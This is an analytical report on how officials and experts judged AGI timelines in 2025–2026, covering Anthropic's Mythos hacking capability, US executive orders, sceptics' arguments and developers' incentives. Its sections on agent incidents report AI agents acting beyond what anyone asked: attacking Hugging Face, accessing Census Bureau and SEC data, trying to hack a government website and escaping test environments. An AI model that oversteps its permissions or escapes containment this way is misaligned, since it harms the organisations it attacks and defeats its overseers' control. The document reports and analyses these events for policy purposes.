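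These officials had reasonably concluded that China was closer behind than they had thought, but R1 was also evidence of how fast AI was advancing everywhere. If a cheap round of reinforcement learning could improve a model that much, American companies with far more chips could presumably push the method further. Amodei made this argument in the same essay, and expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. American officials said very little about that date, although they often discussed the competition with China.

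Von der Leyen passed on a forecast in Paris three weeks after R1 came out. R1 may also have made that forecast sound more plausible to her staff, though Amodei had published a similar one before R1's release.

### How big a jump Mythos was

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to a few large technology companies so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar tool. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk "requiring urgent action". It also pointed out that models had been good at hacking throughout 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6, in February, was notably better.

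An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then work out how to exploit it, for example with an input that makes the program run the attacker's code. Whether officials should have been alarmed depends on which of these skills worried them. Epoch AI assessed the two separately in its review of 11 June.

The review supported Anthropic on Mythos Preview's ability to exploit weaknesses, as UK AISI's tests had. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this skill, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that Mythos couldn't be special because GPT-5.5 scored about as well. Epoch AI said they were relying partly on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly on tests so easy that both models scored close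 to the maximum.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and with so much more searching, older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos found only one minor vulnerability in curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries in the world, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI infers that earlier AI tools had already found what Mythos would have found. Curl may also have few flaws left, in which case the example is weak evidence about any model.

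Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype and that, if they became widely available, organisations would need to fix flaws much faster. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, so an official who had followed that trend should have expected a model like it around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 using the whole interval. The model's arrival in April was a good reason to bring forward work on computer security, but a much weaker reason to expect AGI sooner, because hacking is one skill among many and models' abilities are so uneven.

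Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had criticised Ben Buchanan's timeline, thought the question of AGI was a distraction in the case of Mythos. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he wrote that the model probably wasn't AGI and found it telling that Anthropic's report had so little on its overall capabilities. He added that AI "doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm". Marcus, a leading sceptic, agreed on this with the people who were most worried, and a minister could act on Mythos without taking a side in the argument about timelines.

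### The American orders of June 2026

Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement of Mythos. He again refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but he also said that advanced capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". His January 2025 order had been about removing barriers to AI, so the emphasis had shifted towards the dangers of existing and imminent models.

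The June order set up a voluntary scheme for developers. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's cybersecurity agency and the Treasury would develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA would use to decide which new models counted as frontier models. Developers could ask in advance whether a model in development was likely to qualify.

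A test of what a model can do is a better guide to danger than the Biden administration's compute threshold. But a company can't calculate in advance how its model will score on a secret test, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA set a sensible threshold. The choice of agencies suggests officials were thinking of hacking, probably including attacks on banks.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further and directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, reported that this cut off users outside the United States. ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus* adds that Anthropic shut both models down for all its customers, including Americans, saying that it would otherwise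 have had to verify every user's nationality.

Wider access is a more likely reason for the directive than greater capability. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which partner companies had been using for two months. If wider access was the reason, Epoch AI's review, published the day before, gave some support to the government's concern that general availability would be risky.

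Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to limit that risk, though. American criminals could do as much damage with the model as foreign ones, and the rule would have taken a useful tool from a Dutch hospital's security staff. The rule makes more sense if officials were thinking mainly about foreign governments. In that respect they treated Mythos much as they had treated DeepSeek, as a matter of who was ahead and who might catch up.

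### European officials and the lunch at Evian

European officials drew a different lesson. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, told reporters on 14 June that the new models had benefits for cyber-defence as well as risks, and that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said more bluntly, "We cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners." His view of the United States may have changed, or he may only have seen an example of what he already feared.

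Amodei and the heads of other leading AI companies joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch in Evian on 17 June. Von der Leyen told them that Europe and the United States needed to be "strong partners in AI", according to The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026). She said that their financial systems were interconnected and that Europeans should be able to "safely use the best AI models".

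Afterwards she wrote that AI was developing exponentially. The lunch doesn't seem to have shortened her timeline, because she had described AI's speed in much the same way since 2023 and her forecast of May 2025 was more specific. But the evidence she asked for had changed. In 2025 the Commission had justified her forecast largely by naming chief executives. At the summit, according to ICTbusiness, she wanted G7 countries to exchange information and to cooperate through independent bodies that would evaluate models before their release.

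The lunch was also about access. Before the suspension, the EU had been negotiating for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to use Mythos, and ENISA officials were due to attend a meeting with Anthropic in San Francisco the next day. Sunak had sought early access from Anthropic in 2023. By 2026 Europe needed Washington's consent as well as the developer's, so European leaders had a reason to attend regardless of their views on AGI.

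### Agents that acted outside their tests

The incidents of July and August 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, were different because AI agents did something in the real world that nobody had asked for. The clearest case of a politician taking up a new concern afterwards is Josh Hawley, who investigated OpenAI. Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner also wrote, in their foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, that their concern was "made more pressing by recent events and incidents", which they thought showed how fast AI was developing.

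An agent can get out of a test because it is more capable than its testers expected, or because they left a gap that a weaker agent would also have found. An escape of the second kind is evidence more about the testers than about the pace of AI progress, and officials would need a good technical account of each incident to tell which kind it was. In either case, the incidents were strong evidence that developers could not reliably contain the models they already had, so Hawley's investigation was a proportionate response even for someone who expected AGI in 2050.

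The White House's position changed less. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that on 29 September Vice President Vance still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Nextgov/FCW had reported that same month that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department website. Vance had warned of a collapse in cybersecurity the year before, so he may have seen the incidents as something he had predicted, but they evidently didn't persuade him that the government needed new rules.

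### What Trump meant by "super intelligence"

A week earlier, on 22 September, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that American documents would from then on use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A listener who knew the usual meaning of superintelligence could have thought he was announcing its arrival.

The rest of the speech makes that unlikely. Walker (2026) reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that Trump said "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". He predicted that it would be bigger than the industrial revolution, and promised to "encourage it, not rein it in". He acknowledged that "we have to be careful", but compared warnings that AI would kill everyone to a hoax, and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. Walker could not establish whether Trump was referring to the existing idea of superintelligence, and the White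 House did not immediately respond to Axios.

Trump had disliked the name "artificial intelligence" for more than a year. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the complaint to July 2025, when he launched his AI Action Plan and said of AI, "it's not artificial, it's genius." He tried out "supreme intelligence" that December. The new name therefore came from an old preference of his, not from Mythos or the summer's incidents. Politics may have influenced the timing, since he returned to the subject amid protests over data centres and six weeks before the midterm elections.

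Trump made the change official on 29 September with an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). In the passage Hendrix quotes, the order refers to the "rapidly advancing capabilities" of these technologies and tells the executive branch to use the new term and "not acknowledge" the old one. According to the White House's fact sheet, quoted in Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026), the name "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today". Read literally, that would mean superintelligence already exists. PolitiFact's fact-checkers replied that AI exceeding human thinking in nearly every field "doesn't yet exist", and the companies trying to build it have described it as a goal.

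Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, explains that the order applies the new term to everything US law already defines as AI. That includes spam filters as well as Mythos. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a proper definition to Congress.

Six technology executives, including Amodei and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, signed a separate accord on "super intelligence" the same day. They are among the people who best understand how today's models differ from superintelligence, and their signatures could easily have led officials to think the difference no longer mattered.

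On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work and "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Four days later Trump posted that the White House considered anyone who said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!"

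"Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins," Trump said when discussing a new government website, and he doubted that there would be a second place. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument about AGI in 2024, but he was writing about a particular kind of future system and gave a year for it. Trump was using "Super Intelligence" as his new name for all AI, and he gave no year. His statements that autumn show that he thought AI was enormously important and that the United States had to stay ahead of China, but they don't show when, or whether, he expected machines to surpass people.

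The new vocabulary also makes it harder to tell what other American officials believe. Before September, a cabinet secretary who brought up superintelligence had probably been thinking about it, but now the secretary may only be using the new term. On 13 November, when a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whether AI might be behind a nationwide grounding of flights, he replied, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember." The order applies only as far as the law allows, so the Pentagon's steering committee still has to plan for AGI under the terms Congress chose in 2025.

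## Researchers and executives who argued against near-term AGI

A year before Donald Trump renamed AI "super intelligence", two of his advisers dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, was also skeptical because he thought developers were building the wrong kind of system. Most of the AI researchers who answered a survey published in March 2025 had similar doubts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, thought AI would change the economy slowly however capable it became. Other critics argued that "AGI" was too vague to forecast, or that talk of AGI mostly helped the companies developing AI.

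An official could accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest. Only LeCun's has much to do with when AGI will arrive.

### David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan

David Sacks, a longtime Silicon Valley investor (Lichtenberg, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, 2025), was the White House's special adviser on AI and crypto. On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He described these narratives as predictions that the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he wrote, the leading models were scoring about the same on benchmarks, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising, for example in coding or mathematics. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the post with approval.

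Sacks was right about the summer of 2025, but his observations count against only one scenario, not against near-term AGI in general. Five companies could all reach AGI within a few months of each other. It was also too early to call the scenario wrong, because *AI 2027*, its best-known version, had come out only four months before and placed the runaway improvement in 2027. Sacks did acknowledge that AI was improving strongly and that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

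Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, went further, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". A disappointing model is a reason to expect AGI somewhat later, but it can't disprove a forecast whose date is still years away.

The two men had helped to produce Trump's AI Action Plan that July, according to Fortune (2025), which notes that Krishnan used to work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The plan emphasises frontier AI, new infrastructure and a race for dominance, but never explicitly mentions AGI. Time magazine thought it would grant many of the top AI companies' greatest policy wishes. Advisers who thought AGI wasn't imminent had therefore helped write a plan that suited companies predicting its imminent arrival. The expected date hardly affected the case for these policies, because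 more power stations and less regulation appeal both to someone who wants to win a long commercial race and to someone who expects AGI in 2027.

Venture capitalists also have an interest in light regulation and in a field with several winners. Sacks was therefore not a disinterested judge, though his observations could still be true. In January 2026 he was still warning that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race, Fortune (2026) reported.

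### What the 2025 survey asked

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The AI Now Institute cited the figure to dispute companies' claims that AGI might be as little as two years away. The institute also reported that 84% considered the neural networks behind large models insufficient for AGI.

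AAAI (2025) reports that 475 people took part. About a fifth were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. Most therefore had no stake in a developer's success, which was rare among the people whose views reached officials, but they also had less chance to see unreleased models.

The 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. Researchers with strong opinions about AGI were presumably more likely to choose the AGI questions, though those opinions could have been in either direction.

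The wording of the question matters more than the sample. It asked about a route to AGI and not about a date. Someone who thinks that current approaches will fail may expect a better one quite soon, since thousands of well-funded people are looking for it. The chance of AGI by a given year is

P(current approaches succeed by then) + P(they don't) × P(new ideas succeed by then, if they don't).

Suppose a researcher gives current approaches a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2035 and, if they fail, gives new ideas a 40% chance. The total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%. This researcher would have been among the 76% while thinking AGI by 2035 more likely than not. Another member of the 76% might have put the total at 3%. The two would have given the same answer in this survey but different answers to Grace and colleagues, who had asked for dates.

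What counts as "current approaches" also changes over time. The AAAI ran its study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as the first reasoning models came out. Respondents may have differed on whether training by reinforcement learning was a new approach or a continuation of existing ones.

The result should still have made officials more cautious about forecasts that extrapolate trends. Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast, for example, assumed that developers could reach AGI by continuing to do roughly what they were doing. If three-quarters of academics doubt that, an extrapolation to 2027 deserves less confidence. But the result didn't show that officials could ignore AGI, and the respondents don't seem to have thought they could. Although 70% opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place, 82% wanted public control of any AGI that a private company developed.

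### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In February 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the news agency AFP that developers wouldn't reach human-level AI just by making large language models bigger. Fortune (2025) reported the remark alongside the AAAI result and wrote that most academics appeared to agree with him. He later left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves.

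He likes to make the argument with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported on 30 November 2026. Developers train a typical large model on about 20 trillion tokens, and 20 to 30 trillion is nearly all the text that is publicly available online. At three bytes each, that makes 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in

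16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes.

A small child has thus received as much raw data through the eyes as the model got from the whole internet. LeCun concludes that text covers only a narrow, abstract part of what people know, and that training on text alone will not produce human-level AI.

LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. An hour of looking at a bedroom wall delivers about 7 gigabytes and teaches a child almost nothing, while the same amount of text would fill thousands of books. Children who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still learn to reason well, though LeCun could answer that they learn about the world by touch. His conclusion also applies only to training on text, and developers already train models on images and by reinforcement learning. He could be right about text alone and still be wrong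 about the systems that companies are building.

The AAAI panel made a better version of the argument by listing specific things that models lacked, including long-term planning, the ability to keep learning after training, and memory for particular events. A model that can't remember what it learned on the job a month earlier isn't going to replace many employees. Officials can check every year whether models still lack these abilities.

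In November 2026 Claude and a mathematician, Levent Alpoge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*, and more proofs followed, some from Google. Because Alpoge was involved, the Riemann proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. But the result is very hard to reconcile with the AI Now Institute's claim that AI "cannot, in fact, create" and can only compress or remix what people have already made. It also counts against the argument, in a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius, a position IT之家 likens to LeCun's.

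LeCun's own claim holds up better, because mathematics requires little knowledge of how objects move. A model could prove theorems and still be useless in a kitchen. But *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he has called language models a dead end, and whatever they lack evidently doesn't prevent them from doing some of the hardest thinking that people do. That ability should matter more than physical skill to an official worried about AI that automates research.

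Sceptics have one good reply, which is that a language model working with a proof checker is arguably the hybrid that many researchers had said was needed. More than 60% of the AAAI's respondents had said that human-level reasoning would need to be at least half "symbolic", meaning based on explicit rules, and the Riemann proof was written in Lean, software that checks each logical step by such rules. But if so, the missing part already existed and developers could simply add it, which is a reason to expect AGI sooner.

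LeCun has not revised his view. The interview with the calculation appeared after the Riemann proof. In October he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the summer's incidents were "totally preventable", because the agents had done what they were asked in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". He now has a commercial interest in this position, since AMI Labs will find it easier to attract money and staff if people think language models are nearing their limits. That interest can't explain where the view came from, because he already held it at Meta, which was spending heavily on language models at the time.

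In March 2025, Gary Marcus put the chance of AGI within two to three years at near zero. His estimate is easier to test because the period ends between March 2027 and March 2028. Under a demanding definition of AGI, he hasn't been proved wrong yet.

### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025, twelve days after *AI 2027* came out, the Knight First Amendment Institute published the most influential alternative to it, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

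Their argument depends on separating what a model can do from what it changes. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides Narayanan made for a World Bank conference, divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users find new uses for it, such as making simple apps for themselves. Finally, everyone else adapts, perhaps by coming to expect software tailored to each person. Laboratories control the speed of the first stage, but the speed of the later ones depends on habits, training, law and management.

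Electricity is the standard example. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 essay that Vandenbroeck reposted on his website, points out that Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes had no power outlets until many years later. The essay also cites industry surveys in which 88% of companies' AI pilots never reached production. Such surveys vary a lot in quality, but their results fit the argument.

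Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that AGI is the wrong thing to plan for. In a follow-up that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarised, they wrote that treating AGI as a milestone is "seductive but misguided", because AI's effects will come from long-term adoption rather than a sudden breakthrough. On this view, a finance ministry shouldn't use the arrival of AGI as its signal to reform unemployment insurance.

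This forecast is about the economy and is compatible with almost any date for AGI. AI could match people at nearly every cognitive task in 2028 and then take twenty years to spread through the economy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who accepted their thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it, a warning that applies well to Krishnan.

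The theory works least well where nobody has to wait for an institution to adapt. A criminal can use a new model for hacking on the day it comes out, and so can an agent that escapes from a test. Developers can also use a model in their own research immediately. Narayanan (2026) acknowledges this second exception in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a leading machine-learning conference, saying that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity such as through recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same.

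That is a large exception, because Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues predict recursive self-improvement. The two camps agree on more than the titles of their work suggest. Narayanan concedes that his framework may no longer apply if AI dramatically speeds up AI research. If that doesn't happen, *AI 2027* was wrong about the event on which the rest of its story depends.

In September 2026, Anthropic published estimates of how much of its research it had automated. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan replied that handing a task to AI is not the same as automating it, that automating tasks is not the same as automating the whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. His strongest evidence came from software development, where many people had expected a year earlier that output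 would rise sharply once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, and by his account they release new versions only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. People still do the work that nobody can specify as a task, and that work limits how quickly teams can release software.

He also pointed out that individual scientists have become more productive while collective progress in science has slowed by most measures. If everyone consults the same few models, ideas may become more alike and the slowdown may get worse. His own team had found that AI agents lacked creativity and judgement in open-ended research. This finding supported his argument, but he gave it little weight because developers might soon fix those weaknesses.

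Software is a fair precedent, but AI research may have fewer bottlenecks of this kind. A company can test a new training method in days, without waiting for customers to change how they work. METR's finding that Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster is some evidence of this, but METR's range is wide, and the bottom of it would fit Narayanan's prediction of no sudden change very well.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their thesis but now pay more attention to recursive self-improvement. On 10 November 2026, the day Kokotajlo's group brought forward its forecasts, they and Rishi Bommasani announced a non-profit called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe advanced AI as transformative but still expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change. They also want evidence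 on the prospects for recursive self-improvement. Narayanan suggests that governments regulate fully automated AI research directly, which he thinks would be a better target than compute thresholds. An official who followed that advice would be preparing for much the same event as one persuaded by *AI 2027*.

### Whether AGI is too vague to forecast

Definitions of AGI are "all over the map", wrote Lindsay (2025) in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, for a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Some require human-level intelligence, some only the economically useful parts of it, and others a new form of life. The AI Now Institute cites a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits. A fairly ordinary model might meet that definition if it sold well enough. Sam Altman told Trump in January 2025 that AGI would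 arrive during Trump's term, but that August he said AGI was "not a useful concept".

*The Cost of the AGI Delusion* argues that a policy of racing to AGI is "inherently dubious" if nobody agrees on what would count as reaching it, and that Washington would do better to get existing AI into use across government and industry. The essay warns that China may already be ahead in adopting robots.

The objection is strong when applied to predicted dates. Grace's team surveyed the same field in the same month and got a forecast of 2047 when it asked about tasks and 2116 when it asked about occupations. An official's prediction of "AGI by 2030" is therefore not very informative without a definition of AGI.

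But vagueness is no reason to expect AGI late. If the concept is too unclear for anyone to predict its arrival, it is also too unclear for Krishnan to have seen it disproved. The essay has the same problem, since it criticizes AGI for having no definition and then calls superintelligence unlikely to be imminent. Its evidence is a list of weaknesses that models had supposedly kept since 2022, starting with "shallow reasoning". Within about six months of the essay's opening scene in August 2025, a public model was completing software tasks of about 12 hours half the time, and the Riemann proof came nine months after that.

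A better response is for governments to forecast something narrower than AGI, such as when AI will do a month's work on a software project unaided or carry out a cyberattack against a defended network. The testing institutes already measure things close to both. Everyone can see when these forecasts are wrong, which is a great advantage over forecasts of AGI.

### Whom the talk of AGI serves

The AI Now Institute objects mainly on political grounds, arguing that companies use the promise of AGI to keep investors funding ever larger models, and that the promise also lets governments "sit on their hands" while existing systems harm people. Nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, or parents who object to facial recognition in schools, lose influence when discussion turns to a machine that will supposedly solve everything. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive,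 who played down the climate harm from data centres because he thought AI was more likely than people to solve climate change. A similar critique in Tech Policy Press calls claims about AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract".

These critics also blame people who warn of extinction for making the technology look more powerful than it is. LeCun dislikes the warnings just as much but thinks they harm the companies, and called them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both views could be partly right, since warnings that frighten voters may still excite investors.

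A forecast can be true or false regardless of who benefits from it. The institute draws a parallel with the 1980s, when the Reagan administration, worried about Japan, spent about $1 billion on a Strategic Computing Initiative that failed to meet its own goals. That is a good warning about spending public money out of fear of a rival, but it doesn't settle whether the forecast is true, because today's AI works and the AI of the 1980s mostly didn't.

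The evidence for the claim about distraction is mixed so far. British ministers held a summit on extreme risks in 2023 while putting off legislation, which fits the claim, but they had opposed early regulation before they took up extreme risks. US senators who worried about superhuman AI generally kept talking about children, jobs and fraud. Richard Blumenthal quoted the shortest timelines, then agreed that the arrival date mattered less than the harm AI was already doing.

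Schmidt said at the start of the summer of 2025 that AI wasn't hyped enough, but he later had second thoughts about AGI. He and Selina Xu wrote in the New York Times that Americans should stop obsessing over it. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, in Programmable Mutter, cited their article as one of several signs that Washington's earlier consensus on AI was breaking up.

### Sceptics' access to officials

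Some officials heard from sceptics, so a lack of dissent can't be the only reason officials came to expect AGI soon. Jake Sullivan met sceptics while he was national security adviser. Kapoor and Narayanan contributed to the report that Bengio wrote for 30 governments, and Narayanan took his case to the World Bank. The 73 scientists who wrote to Ursula von der Leyen got a public answer from her spokesperson, though not the retraction they wanted.

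Sacks and Krishnan worked in the White House in 2025, which helped the sceptics more than meetings could. It's less clear that researchers had persuaded the two men. Sacks's post based its argument on benchmark scores and competition between companies, and its list of reasons doesn't include missing abilities or slow adoption. It's also unclear whether researchers persuaded Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who called the attack on Hugging Face the "responsibility of OpenAI management". Forlini notes that LeCun also blames poor oversight, but Bessent could have reached that conclusion from the news.

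The skeptics' influence had limits. Four months after Sacks said the doomers were wrong, Trump signed a defence bill that ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI.

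## Developers' reasons to overstate or understate timelines

David Sacks and Yann LeCun both stood to gain if people thought AGI was a long way off, but the executives who told governments it was close had at least as much to gain from being believed. Investors and researchers were already acting on forecasts that AGI was close in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build AI that improves itself, and that Lilian Weng had left a company she co-founded to lead similar work at OpenAI.

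A short timeline can also help a developer get energy permits, government contracts or restrictions on foreign rivals. But it can alarm the public and prompt regulation, so a company may prefer to be vague about dates when lawmakers are considering new rules. Officials should allow for these motives when deciding how much weight to give a forecast.

### The submissions of March 2025

In early 2025 the White House invited ideas for its AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The company defined "powerful AI" as systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work on their own for days or weeks, and can control laboratory equipment.

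Anthropic wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, a deadline that makes little sense if powerful AI is twenty years away. It also wanted tighter controls on chip exports, including exports of the H20, which was made for the Chinese market. And it proposed that the government find every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to the work. That would have made the government a major customer for companies like Anthropic. Some of its other requests were less convenient for the company, such as requiring developers to test their models if evidence emerged of critical risks to national security.

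Anthropic stated its forecast with varying confidence. In the submission, it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge", but also stated flatly that it "will be built during this Administration". In the summary on its website, Anthropic wrote "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 and attributed this to Amodei's October 2024 essay, in which he had allowed that it might take much longer. An official who read only the summary would have mistaken an earliest plausible date for a central forecast. Anthropic had omitted its own qualification, as Richard Blumenthal and Ursula von der Leyen had omitted similar ones when repeating other people's forecasts.

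OpenAI replied a week later. Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs, wrote that America's AI sector "approaches" AGI. He gave no date for AGI, but wrote that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. OpenAI wanted the federal government to shield companies from state laws on the security of frontier models if they joined a voluntary federal scheme. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with Altman's many earlier calls for regulation.

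Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that very capable AI was close but disagreed about chip export rules. Anthropic wanted to lower the number of chips that many countries could buy without a licence, while OpenAI wanted to scrap the caps on computing power for countries it considered friendly. An official could therefore accept their timelines without supporting either company's policies.

Officials could also accept developers' policies without believing their timelines. When the plan came out in July, Anthropic wrote that many of its recommendations reflected the company's submission, and praised its promise of faster permits. But the plan never explicitly mentions AGI, so a developer's success in lobbying is poor evidence that its forecast persuaded officials.

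### What Altman told the Senate

In May 2023 Altman suggested that the government consider "licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain capability level, according to The Washington Times (2023). GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own.

By 2025, Sam Altman was more definite about AGI than he had been two years earlier, and much less supportive of regulation. In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), he told the Senate Commerce Committee that OpenAI was "now confident" of reaching AGI during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He recalled that his co-founder Greg Brockman had testified in 2016 that AGI was 10 to 100 years away. The new forecast was near the early end of that range.

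But Altman also called AGI "weakly defined", and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level "in many fields". That definition is easier to meet than the one William Saunders had quoted to senators, which requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under Altman's definition, OpenAI could announce AGI on time with a system that still couldn't do most people's jobs. Later in the testimony, he asked for more data centres and power.

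At the hearing Altman said that requiring government approval in advance would be "disastrous". He was answering a leading question, which described a European process as "heavy-handed", according to the transcript on Coconote. He also endorsed risk-based regulation, according to the transcript that Hendrix's Tech Policy Press published. Still, a licence to release a model is a form of prior approval, so he had changed his position. Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* includes the guess that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

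He changed his policy advice again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development. His advice had reversed twice in about three years while he kept saying that AGI was near, so officials have more reason to discount his advice than his forecasts.

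### Who gains from a distant date

Chip company executives have stressed AI's importance or predicted rapid progress, though they would seem to have a good reason to call AGI remote. Export controls on chips are easier to justify if powerful AI is coming soon. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, told the same Senate hearing that AI was a global race and the most transformative technology of our time. She concluded that America should sell its chips widely, because countries that couldn't get them would buy someone else's. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which opposed the chip controls, had also predicted rapid progress. Customers who expect rapid progress buy more chips, which may matter more to these companies than any lobbying advantage they would gain by predicting a distant date.

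Developers more often gain from being vague. Lehane's phrase "approaches AGI" conveys urgency, but nobody can later show it was wrong. A precise date would also lead to awkward questions about what the company expects to happen to people's jobs that year.

### How much to discount a forecast

An official can estimate how far a self-interested claim should move them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose an official gives a 20% chance to AGI within five years, and then a chief executive says that it is coming. The official needs to judge how likely the executive would be to say this if it were true, and how likely if it were false. With illustrative figures of 90% and 60%, the new probability is

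(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%.

The claim is only weak evidence, because the executive would probably have made it even if it were false. The 60% doesn't necessarily reflect dishonesty. An executive who sincerely believes in AGI but predicts it no better than anyone else would also often make the claim when it was false.

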